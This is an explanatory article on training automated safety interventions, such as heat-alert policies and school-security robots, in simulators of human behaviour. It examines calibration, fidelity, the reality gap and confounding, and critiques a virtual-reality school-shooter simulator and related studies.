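# Training safety interventions in simulators of human behaviour: checking fidelity and the risks of learning from a surrogate

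## Why safety interventions are trained on simulated people

A simulator of human behaviour is a computer program that generates what people might do, such as where they walk, how soon they react to an alarm, or whether they follow advice. Engineers use such programs to develop automated safety systems when practice on real people would be dangerous or far too slow. School security is an extreme case. In *Developing a Discrete-Event Simulator of School Shooter Behavior from VR Data*, McClurg and Wagner (2026) wanted to train two mobile robots to pursue an attacker through a school building and so reduce the number of victims. The robots could not practise in real shootings, and the nearest safe substitute was a virtual-reality study in which participants play the attacker. Each episode takes a participant five minutes, and the robots needed about 15,000 episodes. Running them with participants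 would have taken 52.1 days without a break, whereas a simulator that imitated the participants took less than nine hours.

The figure of 52.1 days understates how long the work would take in a laboratory, because it assumes sessions run around the clock. The 1,250 hours would fill about 156 eight-hour working days, excluding recruitment, and any change to the robots' equipment or instructions would require new participants. The virtual-reality studies behind the simulator had produced a total of 210 sessions.

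Other fields also use simulated people in place of real ones. Designers of aircraft collision-avoidance systems use models of pilot response to decide when to instruct a pilot to climb or descend. Researchers try out the timing of health apps' phone prompts on simulated patients and phone users. Developers train conversational assistants in dialogues where a second language model plays the user.

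### Learning by trial and error

A heat-warning service is a simple example of a system that has to choose when to act, because it makes one decision a day. *Optimizing Heat Alert Issuance with Reinforcement Learning* (Considine, Nethery and colleagues, 2025) models this problem for US counties. The service is the *agent*, which makes the decisions. Each day from May to September it takes one of two *actions*: it issues an alert or it does not. The *state* is what the service knows when it chooses, including how hot the day is by local standards, how that compares with the last three days, the date, how many alerts went out in the past fortnight, whether one went out yesterday, and how many remain in the season's allowance. After each action, the service receives a *reward*, a number that is higher when fewer people go to hospital with heat-related illnesses.

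A *policy* is a rule that assigns to every state either an action or a probability for each possible action. An *intervention policy* is the rule an automated system uses to choose actions, based on what it observes, to try to prevent harm.

The allowance exists because people stop heeding warnings that come too often, a problem that public-health researchers call alert fatigue. This makes it hard to decide when to alert, because the service has to weigh the admissions an alert would prevent today against its effect on tomorrow's alert. Suppose that a county expects 100 admissions on Monday and 150 on Tuesday, and that an alert prevents 10 per cent of a day's admissions, or only 2 per cent if there was also an alert the day before. A service that considers each day separately will alert on both days and prevent 13 admissions, 10 on Monday and 3 on Tuesday. A service that alerts only on Tuesday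 will prevent 15.

The formal name for a problem of this kind is a *Markov decision process*. In such a process the current state and action are enough to fix the odds of the next state and of the reward, and nothing earlier matters. That is why yesterday's alert has to be part of the state. Without it, two Tuesdays could look identical to the service and yet respond quite differently to a warning. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, point out that a designer can always restore the property by putting the whole history into the state, though the result may be too large to use. For a problem with $H$ decisions, 152 in a heat season, the best policy $\pi^*$ is the one with the highest expected total reward:

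$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R_t\right]$$

where $R_t$ is the reward after decision $t$ and the expectation runs over everything that chance and the policy might bring about. In problems without a fixed end, designers usually multiply later rewards by a factor below one, so that the sum stays finite.

*Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for finding such a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, observes the resulting state and reward, and shifts its policy towards whatever has brought more reward, without being given a list of correct actions. Because it starts with no information about which actions work, it has to try some that turn out badly. When results depend partly on chance, it also has to try each action many times to estimate its average result.

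Learning from scratch on real people is hard to defend. A heat service that did so would stay silent through some dangerous heatwaves to find out what happens when it gives no warning, and each county would supply only one season of decisions a year. In a survey of systems that act on people, Gazi and colleagues explain that experiments are limited because an action may harm the person, burden them, or drive them away. Someone who deletes a health app provides no more data. Gazi and colleagues contrast this with an agent that learned to race cars in the video game Gran Turismo, where a crash injures no one and the game hardly changes between practice and competition.

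### From human subjects to a working system

A *surrogate simulator* is a cheap model that replaces real people, or a costly experiment, while a policy is in training. Its makers begin with a general form for the behaviour and then set the numbers in it. In the heat simulator, the expected rate of hospital admissions in state $s$ is

$$\rho(a) = \lambda(s)\,\bigl(1 - a\,\tau(s)\bigr)$$

where $a$ is 1 if the service issues an alert and 0 if it does not, $\lambda$ is the rate without an alert, and $\tau$ is the share of admissions that an alert prevents. In the invented example $\lambda$ gave 100 admissions and then 150, while $\tau$ was 10 per cent for a fresh alert and 2 per cent for a repeated one. Considine and colleagues estimated both functions from weather data, past alerts and hospital records. That step is *calibration*: setting a simulator's parameters so that its output agrees with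 recorded human behaviour. SimTK's *Calibration*, a glossary page for engineers and biomedical modellers, takes a more general definition from a NASA standard, in which the model has to agree better with a "referent", the real thing it represents.

*Fidelity* is how closely a simulator reproduces the real behaviour that matters for a stated use. The use matters because the same error can be harmless for one purpose and serious for another. Suppose that a repeated alert in the example really prevents 5 per cent of admissions, but only 2 per cent in the simulator. With alerts on both days, the simulator predicts 237 admissions when the true number is 232.5. A hospital planning its beds could ignore this error of less than 2 per cent, but a service deciding when to send alerts could not. In reality, two alerts prevent 17.5 admissions and one prevents 15, but in the simulator two prevent only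 13, so a service that trusts it will wait when it should send an alert.

Physical detail can hide an error of this sort. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a paper on social simulation with language models, uses the term "physics washing" for cases where a precise physical environment makes an untested model of behaviour look credible. For example, an accurate floor plan is not evidence of where an attacker will go. The paper's remedy is to calibrate the behaviour against independent human data before combining it with the physical model.

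The *reality gap*, or sim-to-real gap, is the difference between how a policy performs in the simulator and how it performs with real people. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, the gap is $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call this quantity the performance gap and keep "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments. The distinction matters because a flawed simulator can still yield a sound policy. If repeated alerts prevent 3 per cent of admissions in reality but 2 per cent in the simulator, waiting for Tuesday is still the right choice. A small performance gap also doesn't make a policy good. A service that never issued an alert would prevent no admissions, yet it might perform almost identically in the simulator and in the county.

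To build a safety system for a danger such as an attack in a school, researchers study human subjects in a situation that resembles the real one, fit a simulator to the records, train a policy in the simulator, and then deploy the policy among people. This process can fail in three places.

The people studied may differ from the people an intervention is meant to influence. Participants who play an attacker in virtual reality know that nobody will die. The problem is milder for heat alerts, which go out to everyone, while the hospital records come from Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. The target population can also change over time. Gazi and colleagues describe HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that encourages walking. Its successive versions went to sedentary adults in the Midwest, then to adults with high blood pressure in the Northwest,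 then to adults with obesity in the Southwest, so data from one group were a doubtful guide to the next.

The simulator may also misrepresent the people whose behaviour it copies. Considine and colleagues left heat stroke out of their hospital data because earlier research had found more admissions for it when alerts were in force. Warnings possibly make people recognise their symptoms and seek care. A simulator fitted to those records without correcting for this would have treated alerts as a cause of harm, and a policy trained in it would have learned not to issue them.

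People may also behave differently once the new policy acts on them. Records show how people behaved under the system in place at the time, which for heat was the National Weather Service's alert practice. A policy that issues alerts in longer runs exposes the public to conditions that the records hardly cover. In the school case, no participant had faced the learned policy when McClurg and Wagner published it.

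Checking one link between a simulator and the people it is meant to represent does not check the others. A simulator can match its laboratory data in every respect and still misrepresent those people if the laboratory participants behaved differently from them.

### Why a person is harder to simulate than a robot arm

Robotics has used simulators in this way for years, with most success on tasks that don't involve people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024), a survey of real-world applications, reports fewer successes in working with people than in walking or handling objects. It attributes the difference largely to the cost of collecting human data and the difficulty of modelling human behaviour.

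To simulate a robot arm, Aljalbout and colleagues explain, a programmer starts from known physical laws, estimates quantities such as mass and friction, and computes the motion in small time steps. The result is never perfect, because real joints flex, a draining battery weakens the motors, and contact between surfaces is hard to model accurately. Still, the engineer knows what kind of law applies and has a fair idea of what the model leaves out. Programmers have no such law to start from when simulating human choices, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that robot simulators typically use simplified human figures that follow preset paths and have a few basic reactions.

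Very dense crowds are an exception. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Human Behavior Simulation*, describe models of them that borrow equations from fluid physics. These equations apply because people in a crush have little choice about how they move and mostly go where their neighbours push them. When people do have a choice, modellers have to guess how they make it. For example, they have to guess when a person supervising a robot will take over the controls. *Q-OIL* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from such takeovers, cites one earlier model in which the decision depends on the person's own idea of how the robot works, and another in which it depends on how far the robot's latest action falls short of a reference policy. It proposes instead that people step in when progress seems slow. Robots trained under these different rules would learn different behaviour, and *Q-OIL* warns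 that methods tuned to a wrong rule may fail with real users.

People also differ from one another far more than two robot arms of the same model do. Zhang and colleagues argue that these differences are fairly small in basic bodily behaviour and larger in economic and social behaviour, which norms and culture influence. A simulator based on average behaviour can therefore misrepresent everyone. For example, if half of a town obeys every heat alert and the other half ignores them all, a simulator in which everyone obeys every second alert will predict the total correctly but no individual's behaviour. Fitting a separate model to each person would avoid this, but one person seldom provides enough data. Researchers therefore pool records across people, which makes the estimates more stable but, as Gazi and colleagues warn, pulls the policy towards the population average.

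Data are scarcest for the situations where safety systems matter most. A laboratory can run a robot arm all night, and some projects have collected millions of grasps. Emergencies are rare, and the people in them don't record what they do. McClurg and Wagner observe that detailed behavioural data from real shootings are limited and cannot be collected systematically. Even heat, which comes every summer, has so small an effect on any one place that Considine and colleagues excluded counties with 65,000 or fewer inhabitants because they would have had very few hospital admissions to analyse.

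The last difficulty is that people, unlike the arm, form expectations about the system that acts on them and adjust their behaviour. How much this matters depends on the task. The 2024 robotics survey finds it easier to write down rules for pedestrians, who merely share a corridor with a robot, than for someone who works with the robot on a joint task. Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022), in *i-Sim2Real*, met the problem when they built a robot to play table tennis with people. To model how a person plays against a robot, they needed recordings of people playing against one, which required a robot that could already play. They began with a crude model made from recordings of a person hitting balls across the table while the robot did nothing. They trained the robot on that model, let it play the same person, updated the model from the new recordings, and repeated the cycle.

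Each round of training puts a partly trained machine in front of a person. In table tennis, its mistakes only lose rallies. An intervention against a school attacker can be trained this way only in virtual reality, where the participants are again playing a part.

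## Human-subject data and the problem of stand-in participants

A *stand-in participant* plays the role of someone researchers cannot study directly. The people who played attackers for the school simulator were stand-ins. Role-play in virtual reality lets researchers repeat the same scene for every participant, change one feature at a time and record each movement, but the participants know that the danger is not real.

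Other kinds of data come from the people an intervention is meant for. Operational recordings, such as radar tracks of aircraft whose pilots received a collision warning, capture people with their own lives at stake, but only in situations that arose under the system then in use. Conversation logs, the stored exchanges between users and a chatbot, have the same limit, since they show what people wrote to one assistant and not what they would have written to another. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign who receives an intervention, or when. Some trials of health apps randomise each user several times a day. Trials give the most direct evidence of what an intervention does, but only for the versions tested and the people who enrolled, and researchers could not run one during an attack on a school.

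### Why recorded habits do not reveal an effect

A simulator used to train an intervention policy needs a *response model*, the part that determines how people react to the intervention. Records of people's usual behaviour are not enough to build one. Recordings of people walking through a building can show which routes they prefer, but not what they would do if a robot blocked the way. Even when the records include the intervention, its effect may be hard to separate from the circumstances that led someone to use it.

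In the heat alert example, suppose that a county has 120 hospital admissions on a hot day and 80 on a mild one without an alert, and that an alert prevents 10 per cent of admissions on either kind of day. The service issues alerts on nine hot days out of ten and on one mild day out of ten. If there are equal numbers of hot and mild days, days with an alert average 104.4 admissions and days without one average 84. Comparing only these averages would wrongly suggest that alerts increase admissions.

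Write $A = 1$ for a day with an alert and $A = 0$ for a day without one. Let $Y(1)$ be the admissions that would occur on a given day with an alert, and $Y(0)$ the admissions on the same day without one. Only one of the two ever happens. The difference between the recorded averages then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A{=}1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A{=}0] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid A{=}1]}_{\text{effect of the alerts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid A{=}1] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid A{=}0]}_{\text{difference between the days}}$$

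In the example, the alerts prevent 11.6 admissions on an average alert day, but those days would have had 32 more admissions than the others even without alerts, so the recorded difference is $-11.6 + 32 = 20.4$. If the service tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to issue an alert, hot and mild days would be equally common in both groups. The 32-admission difference would then be zero on average, and the records would show 90 admissions with an alert and 100 without.

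Data are *observational* when somebody other than the researchers chose when to intervene. Analysts can correct for those choices by comparing hot days only with hot days, and mild days with mild days. This works if the records include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome, and if the service sometimes chose differently on similar days. If it issued an alert on every day above 40 degrees, the records would include no such day without an alert. Randomisation makes the first condition unnecessary and, if every option has some chance of being chosen, guarantees the second.

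### The robot experiment in virtual reality

The school simulator could include a response to robots because an earlier experiment had varied what the robots did. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, McClurg and Wagner (2025) examined whether a robot could delay an attacker and reduce the number of victims. They recruited 172 university students and staff between October and December 2024. They excluded 13 people who stopped because of physical discomfort, 7 who stopped because of emotional discomfort, and 2 whose equipment failed. The remaining 150 were all men, with a mean age of 23.5.

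Each participant wore a headset, practised with the controls and toured a virtual copy of Columbine High School in Colorado, where a mass shooting took place in 1999. He then had five minutes to shoot as many simulated people as possible. In most conditions two robots, one on each floor, tried to interfere. They were either passive, following him at a distance, or aggressive, moving to where a model predicted he would go. They distracted him by their presence alone, with lights and a siren, or with lights, a siren and smoke. This would have made six combinations, but participants in pilot sessions rarely noticed a passive robot without smoke, so the team dropped those two. Each of the other four had 30 participants, as did a control condition without a robot.

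| Condition | Mean victims | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | 35.23 | 15.99 |
| Aggressive robot, presence alone | 32.10 | 12.57 |
| Aggressive robot, lights and siren | 29.23 | 12.73 |
| Passive robot, lights, siren and smoke | 24.80 | 14.17 |
| Aggressive robot, lights, siren and smoke | 18.83 | 12.45 |

The aggressive robot with smoke reduced the average number of victims by 46.6 per cent. The two averages were 1.14 standard deviations apart (Cohen's $d$), which is a large effect, but its size is uncertain because each group had 30 people. A 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from about 9 to 24 fewer victims.

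The evidence that robots help in general is weaker. Across all four robot conditions the average was 26.24 victims, 25.5 per cent below the control. The *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least this large if robots had no effect, was 0.008. But the team had preregistered 45 hypotheses (filed them publicly before the study), and testing many hypotheses will produce some low p-values by luck. The Holm–Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for this, raised the p-value to 0.057, just above the usual limit of 0.05. McClurg gives both values but relies mainly on the uncorrected ones, because the work is exploratory and a strict correction could hide trends worth following up. The result for the aggressive robot with smoke remains significant after correction, with a p-value of 0.001.

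Most of the benefit seems to come from the smoke. Adding it to an aggressive robot that already had lights and a siren cut the number of victims by 35.6 per cent, with a corrected p-value of 0.021. Adding lights and a siren to a bare robot cut the number by 8.9 per cent, which could easily be chance. The aggressive approach did 24.1 per cent better than the passive one, but this was not statistically significant either. With groups of 30, a true effect of that size would reach significance only about four times in ten, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the approach matters.

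It is also unclear whether the team randomly assigned participants to the robot and no-robot groups. McClurg reports that the team assigned 150 recruits to conditions at random, but elsewhere describes the control group as coming from a previous study. That study's 90 participants and the 120 who faced robots add up to exactly the 210 sessions behind the simulator, which suggests that the same 30 control sessions belong to both studies. If the team ran those sessions separately, differences in recruitment or pay could explain part of the difference in results between the robot and no-robot groups. Comparisons among the four robot conditions would not have this problem.

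The other figures in the scene followed programmed rules. The simulated students and staff stayed relaxed until they saw the attacker, a victim or someone alarmed. They then had a 75 per cent chance of hiding and a 25 per cent chance of fleeing, and none fought back. The robots received the participant's position, on the assumption that surveillance cameras would supply it, and had no sensor errors, mechanical faults or delays, so a real robot would probably do worse. Real smoke might also slow people trying to escape, which McClurg lists among the side effects still to be studied.

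### The claim that role-players match real attackers

Psychologists use the term *ecological validity* to mean, roughly, the extent to which behaviour in a study resembles behaviour in the setting it is about. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, a critique of the term, traces its popularity to a worry expressed by the psychologist Ulric Neisser that an artificial situation may differ from everyday life in crucial ways, and that its results may therefore be irrelevant to what researchers want to explain. Asking which behaviour carries over is more useful than asking whether virtual reality is valid in general, because a setting can be realistic in one respect and not in another.

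There is some reason to prefer virtual reality to a questionnaire. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of experiments in which people face choices such as whom to save, describes skin conductance evidence that virtual scenes arouse more emotion than written ones. But it also cites researchers who do not claim that people act in virtual reality exactly as they would outside it.

The most direct way to check a simulation's fidelity is to observe the same people in the simulated and real settings. *Behavioral Monitoring of Sexual Offenders Against Children in Virtual Risk Situations* describes an experiment in which 43 patients with schizophrenia shopped in a virtual supermarket and a real one, and researchers compared how many correct products they chose and how long they took. The paper's own participants were real offenders rather than stand-ins, but at the time no data existed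 on whether their virtual behaviour predicted what they would do outside the simulation, so recruiting the right people does not by itself establish fidelity.

For school attackers even that part is out of reach, because most die during the attack or go to prison. Researchers can only compare role-players with records of past attacks. In *Using Virtual Reality To Simulate And Study The Movements Of School Shooters*, McClurg and Wagner (2025) made this comparison for 90 participants and found their behaviour "statistically equivalent" to that of real attackers "in most scenarios".

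An *equivalence test* is a statistical test of whether two quantities differ by less than a margin fixed in advance. It is stricter than failing to find a difference, which can happen because the sample is small. Suppose real attackers walk at 1.2 metres per second on average and the researchers set a margin of 0.2. Role-players pass only if the data rule out a true average below 1.0 or above 1.4. With a margin of 0.8, almost any group of adults would pass, so passing would be weak evidence that role-players walk at about the same speed as real attackers.

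McClurg and Wagner took their bounds from historical data. Their abstract does not name the test or give the number of real attacks behind those bounds, and the robot paper's summary of the result adds only the measures. It lists these in one place as the number of shots, their accuracy and the number of victims, and in another as accuracy and the *rates* of shots and victims. The difference matters because every virtual session lasted five minutes, while real attacks vary in length. The two later papers also omit the words "in most scenarios" when they cite the finding, so a reader of either would not learn that equivalence failed in some scenarios.

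In a separate check, a model fitted to the participants' movements predicted the paths of real attackers more accurately, with 24.4 per cent less error at the end of the path. This is useful evidence that role-players and attackers move through a building in somewhat similar ways. But past attackers did not face robots like these, so neither the paths nor the equivalence result can establish that role-players respond to a robot as an attacker would, and the policy depends on that response.

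### The objection to simulated school shootings

The best-known criticism of such studies concerns an earlier experiment by a different team. The *SIMEX 20-6 After-Action Report* (2020) describes a virtual-reality exercise sponsored in August 2020 by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security. Ten people played teachers, 20 university students played pupils, and computer-controlled characters filled the rest of the school. The organisers varied whether an armed school police officer was present, whether classroom doors locked automatically and who could announce a lockdown. Over 24 runs, casualties averaged 7 per cent of the school's population with an officer and 13 per cent without. The report recommended that schools consider employing an officer.

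The American research organisation Child Trends rejected that step in *School Shooting Simulation Studies Should Not Inform Policymakers’ Safety Responses* (2021). It argued that adults in a safe laboratory cannot be assumed to act like terrified children, and that officers may not act like the people who played them. It noted that officers at Columbine and two other very deadly shootings either did not confront the attackers directly or were ineffective. Child Trends also argued that an exercise about one emergency cannot measure how an officer affects a school on all other days. In support, it cited a study by Gottfredson and colleagues in which schools that increased their police presence went on to suspend, expel or otherwise exclude more pupils than matched schools that did not.

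The two kinds of evidence have opposite weaknesses. Gottfredson and colleagues studied real pupils, but officers were not randomly assigned to schools, and matching can correct only for measured differences. CISA randomised the order of its runs, apart from some rearrangement for practical reasons, so an officer's presence probably did change the outcome inside the exercise. But the participants were stand-ins, and the same student played the attacker in all 24 runs, which gives a better estimate of how he behaves and almost no information about how attackers differ. CISA attributes one result to his habits, suggesting that automatic locks might have reduced casualties if he had chosen another strategy.

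Measures to protect the participants widened the gap further. CISA admitted only people whose psychological assessment fell in the normal range, and the student who played the attacker saw everyone else as "zombie-like" figures. Everyone also knew that a shooting was coming, and the teachers had to be told not to lock their doors too early.

Child Trends extended its criticism to other simulation studies of the same design. The robot experiment avoids the problem of relying on a single attacker, since it used 150 attackers. It also uses scripted characters instead of adults imitating frightened children, but this leaves the same doubt about how real pupils would behave.

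McClurg offers a fuller defence of using volunteers as attackers. The participants were demographically similar to school mass shooters, who are 96 per cent male with a mean age of 22.8 in the available data. On average, they rated how seriously they took the task at 4.35 out of 5 and how immersed they felt at 3.82. Police reports describe most attackers as calm and deliberate, so a volunteer with the same goal might make similar choices without sharing the attacker's motives. There is also no ethical way to run the experiment in a real school.

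These arguments vary in strength. The participants' average age matches the attackers', but the attackers' ages have a standard deviation of 8.1 years, so many attackers were under 18, and the experiment excluded minors. A high rating for seriousness means that participants tried to do what the experimenter asked, which people also do in games. The argument from calm behaviour is better because it explains why motive might matter less than expected. But it assumes that attackers want as many victims as possible, and CISA cites a statistic that nearly three quarters of school shootings are planned to target a particular person. That figure covers all school shootings, not only mass shootings, so the assumption may still hold for the attacks the robots are meant for.

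Using stand-ins is justified because there is no ethical alternative, but this does not show how accurately they represent attackers. Child Trends does not explain how a school should judge a new device for an emergency too rare and too dangerous for a trial. Researchers can study police officers through matched comparisons of real schools because thousands of schools already employ officers, but no such records exist for a robot that no school has used in an attack.

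## How recorded behaviour is turned into a simulator

McClurg and Wagner's simulator uses the recordings of participants to generate new attacks, one region of the building at a time. It picks where the attacker goes next, samples how long he stays and what happens there, and adjusts the result for the robots' positions.

### From a log to a list of visits

A *discrete-event simulation* represents a process as a series of events and assumes that nothing relevant changes between them, so its clock can jump from one event to the next. In the school simulator, the main events are the attacker's moves between regions. If he enters a room 40 seconds into the attack and the program draws a stay of 12 seconds, the clock jumps to 52 seconds, when he leaves.

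This makes the simulator fast. During training, a five-minute attack took about two seconds, including the time spent updating the policy.

The simulator represents the building as a *graph*, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines. Each node is a region, such as a room or a stretch of corridor, and a line joins two regions if someone can walk directly between them. The distance between two regions is the length of the shortest route along the lines.

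The recordings are much more detailed than the graph. McClurg logged each participant's position, facing direction, gaze, pupil size, shots, reloads and surrounding objects twice a second, so a five-minute session fills 600 rows. To match the graph, consecutive rows from the same region are combined into one record of a visit, with its length and the number of shots and victims. In 60 sessions without a robot, participants averaged 38.6 visits per session, so about 39 records replace the 600 rows.

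The shorter list loses the participant's path inside a room, where he looked, and the order of events during a visit. The order would matter if a robot arrived halfway through, because the record gives the number of victims for the whole visit but not how many there were before the robot came in.

### Choosing the next region

The simplest way to predict movement is to count where participants went from each place. If they left a certain corridor 50 times and entered the library 30 of those times, the estimated probability of going from that corridor to the library is 60 per cent. But these estimates are unreliable for places that few participants visited, and they can't be used in another school.

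McClurg and Wagner used a *graph neural network*, a model that learns from the features of each node and of the nodes around it. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, introduced the type they chose, GraphSAGE. Each region starts with six numbers, which are features that McClurg and Wagner selected to describe what kind of place it is and how it connects to the rest of the building. The network then updates each region's numbers using those of its neighbours. In one version of the method, the update is

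$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\left(W^{(k)}\left[\,h_v^{(k-1)},\ \operatorname{mean}_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\right]\right)$$

where $h_v^{(k)}$ is the list of numbers for region $v$ after $k$ rounds, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, $W^{(k)}$ holds the weights that the network learns, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. After one round, a corridor's numbers reflect the rooms that open off it. After two, they also reflect what lies beyond those rooms. Hamilton and colleagues found that two rounds were enough for good results on their own problems, which included classifying proteins and Reddit posts.

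The network uses these numbers to calculate a probability for each region the attacker could enter next. Training adjusts the weights so that the regions participants entered receive high probabilities. In a simulated attack, the program picks the next region at random according to these probabilities. If it always picked the most likely region, attacks that began in the same place would tend to follow the same route.

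Unlike a count, the network can be applied to new buildings, because it learns how features relate to choices and a programmer can work out any building's features from its floor plan. Hamilton and colleagues designed GraphSAGE for this kind of generalisation and tested it on entire graphs that were absent from its training data. McClurg and Wagner likewise tested their model on the routes of real attackers in other buildings. However, all the participants moved through the same virtual school, so anything the network learned about libraries, for example, comes from one library. A floor plan also leaves out what participants could see and hear, and a participant may have turned left because people were running that way.

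### Drawing the time and outcomes of a visit

For each region the attacker enters, the simulator must set how long the attacker stays, how many shots are fired and how many victims there are. McClurg and Wagner compared three ways to set these values. The simplest uses the participants' averages for every visit. Another, *sampling*, draws each value at random from a distribution with the same mean and spread as the records. The third, *coupling*, draws only the length of stay at random, then multiplies it by the participants' average rates of shots and victims to get the other two.

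They tried each method with statistics for individual regions, for groups of regions and for the whole building, which made nine versions. Statistics for individual regions keep the most detail but need the most data, and the 60 sessions without a robot contain only about 2,300 visits, spread unevenly over the building. Where a region has too few visits for a stable estimate, the simulator uses the statistics of its group, or those of the whole building if the group also has too few. This avoids relying on two or three unusual visits, but it makes rarely visited places look more typical than they may be.

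The random draws come from a *truncated normal distribution*, a bell curve with its ends cut off. The cut is necessary because an ordinary bell curve extends below zero, and a length of stay can't be negative. McClurg and Wagner cut the curve symmetrically, which keeps the mean the same. The drawback is that the result is still symmetric, while lengths of stay usually are not, since people pass through most rooms quickly and linger in a few.

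Suppose a region has ten recorded visits, nine lasting 4 seconds and one lasting 44. The mean is 8 seconds and the standard deviation is 12. A bell curve centred on 8 seconds and cut off at 0 and 16 has the right mean, but its standard deviation cannot exceed about 4.6. Most of its draws will be fairly close to 8 seconds, a length that no participant recorded, and it will never produce the 44-second visit, which accounts for more than half of the total time spent in the region. A robot that needs 20 seconds to arrive would find the attacker still there on the 44-second visit, but in the simulator it would always arrive too late.

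A bell curve is also a poor fit for the number of victims per visit. Participants without a robot averaged 33.0 victims over 38.6 visits, fewer than one per visit, so some visits must have had none. A distribution over whole numbers that allows many zeros would be more natural.

McClurg and Wagner used coupling with region-level statistics when they later compared strategies for the robots. Coupling guarantees that longer visits produce more shots and victims, but it also removes chance from everything except the length of stay. Without robots, two ten-second visits to the same room always produce the same number of victims.

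In every version, the statistics are calculated for each location, not for each participant or point in time. A second visit to the cafeteria therefore has the same distribution as the first, although many people there would have fled by then. The simulated attacker also has no lasting traits. In the recordings, a participant who aimed well in one room probably aimed well in the next, but the simulator treats each visit as if a new average participant had walked in. McClurg and Wagner note that the statistics also depend on the time of day, the number of people in the building and the attacker's weapons, none of which they varied.

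### Adding the robots

In 60 sessions with robots, participants averaged 29.2 visits, compared with 38.6 in sessions without them, so the mean stay rose from 7.8 to 10.3 seconds. They fired almost as many shots, 92.0 compared with 93.7, but the number of victims fell from 33.0 to 21.8.

The simulator represents these changes with a separate term, which is its response model. For any outcome of a visit, such as its length or the number of victims,

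$$Y_{\text{adjusted}} = Y_{\text{baseline}} + R\,k$$

where $Y_{\text{baseline}}$ is the value without robots, $R$ is the combined influence of the robots at that moment, and $k$ is the change in the outcome per unit of influence. The influence depends on how far away each robot is:

$$R = \alpha \sum_i S_i\, w_i, \qquad w_i = e^{-\lambda D_i}$$

$D_i$ is the distance along the graph from robot $i$ to the attacker. The weight $w_i$ is 1 when the robot and the attacker are in the same region and shrinks as the distance grows, at a rate set by $\lambda$. The factor $S_i$ can make one robot count more than another, and $\alpha$ sets the overall scale.

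As an invented example, suppose an attacker enters a room where the baseline is a stay of 20 seconds with 2 victims. Suppose also that $\lambda = 0.693$, so that a robot's weight halves with each region of distance, that $S_i = 1$ for both robots, and that $\alpha = 0.8$. The value of $k$ is $+8$ seconds for the length of stay and $-1.2$ for the number of victims. If one robot is one region away and the other is three, their weights are 0.5 and 0.125, and $R = 0.8 \times 0.625 = 0.5$. The stay becomes $20 + 0.5 \times 8 = 24$ seconds, and the average number of victims becomes $2 - 0.5 \times 1.2 = 1.4$.

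| Robots' distance from the attacker (invented example) | $R$ | Stay (seconds) | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robots | 0 | 20.0 | 2.00 |
| One region and three regions | 0.5 | 24.0 | 1.40 |
| Same region and three regions | 0.9 | 27.2 | 0.92 |
| Both in the same region | 1.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 |

In the last row, the formula adds up the influence of two robots in the same room, so the second has as much effect as the first and together they prevent nearly all the harm. The figure of 0.08 comes entirely from the formula, because the experiment had one robot on each floor and never recorded two side by side. A second siren might add little to the first, in which case the sum exaggerates the benefit of sending both robots to the same place.

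The effect is also additive, so with both robots in the room the formula removes 1.92 victims whatever the baseline is. That is a 96 per cent reduction from a baseline of 2 victims, and 19 per cent from a baseline of 10. With a baseline of 1, the result is negative and has to be raised to zero. The heat-alert simulator of Considine and colleagues avoids this by multiplying, so that an alert prevents a share of admissions. Multiplying seems more natural for smoke as well, because spoiling an attacker's aim should make him miss a share of his targets. Estimating a separate $k$ for each region reduces the problem, since the effect can then be larger in a crowded region than in an empty one. McClurg and Wagner do measure how strongly the victim rate in different regions depends on the robots, but visits to the same region still vary.

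The formula changes what happens during a visit to a region but not which region the attacker chooses next. A robot that blocks a doorway therefore does not make the simulated attacker turn round, although this is one of the more obvious effects a robot might have. The formula also omits the time since the attacker first met a robot, so the tenth encounter has the same effect as the first.

Distance on the graph is only a rough measure of what a person notices. A robot behind a closed door one region away has the same weight as one in full view at the same distance. More importantly, it can hardly distinguish the passive robot from the aggressive one in the experiment. The passive robot stayed only five metres behind the participant, so both robots would often have been in his region or the next one. Yet McClurg found that participants looked at the aggressive robot almost three times as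 much as at the passive one.

The simulator's robot data appear to mix the passive and aggressive styles. The two groups that faced smoke averaged 24.80 victims with a passive robot and 18.83 with an aggressive one. The midpoint of these averages is 21.8, which matches the average for the simulator's 60 robot sessions. No other pair of robot conditions has a midpoint within two victims of that average. Combining the two smoke groups would also give a standard deviation of about 13.6, close to the reported 13.7.

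Pooling the two styles is statistically reasonable because it doubles the sample and the difference between them was not significant. But if the difference is real, the simulator underestimates the effect of a robot that confronts the attacker and overestimates the effect of one that trails him. The comparison data would also contain no robots without smoke, so the simulated effect would be that of a robot that releases smoke.

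### Other kinds of simulator

Hand-written rules need the least data. Briggs and Kennedy (2016) used them in an *agent-based model*, a simulation in which each person follows explicit rules. They examined whether the intended victims of a shooting could reduce casualties by acting quickly against the attacker. This method harms no one and lets researchers rerun an event under different conditions, but the right rules are hard to find. Other models of shootings have made the attacker move at random or walk towards the nearest person. McClurg and Wagner recorded participants in virtual reality to replace such assumptions with data.

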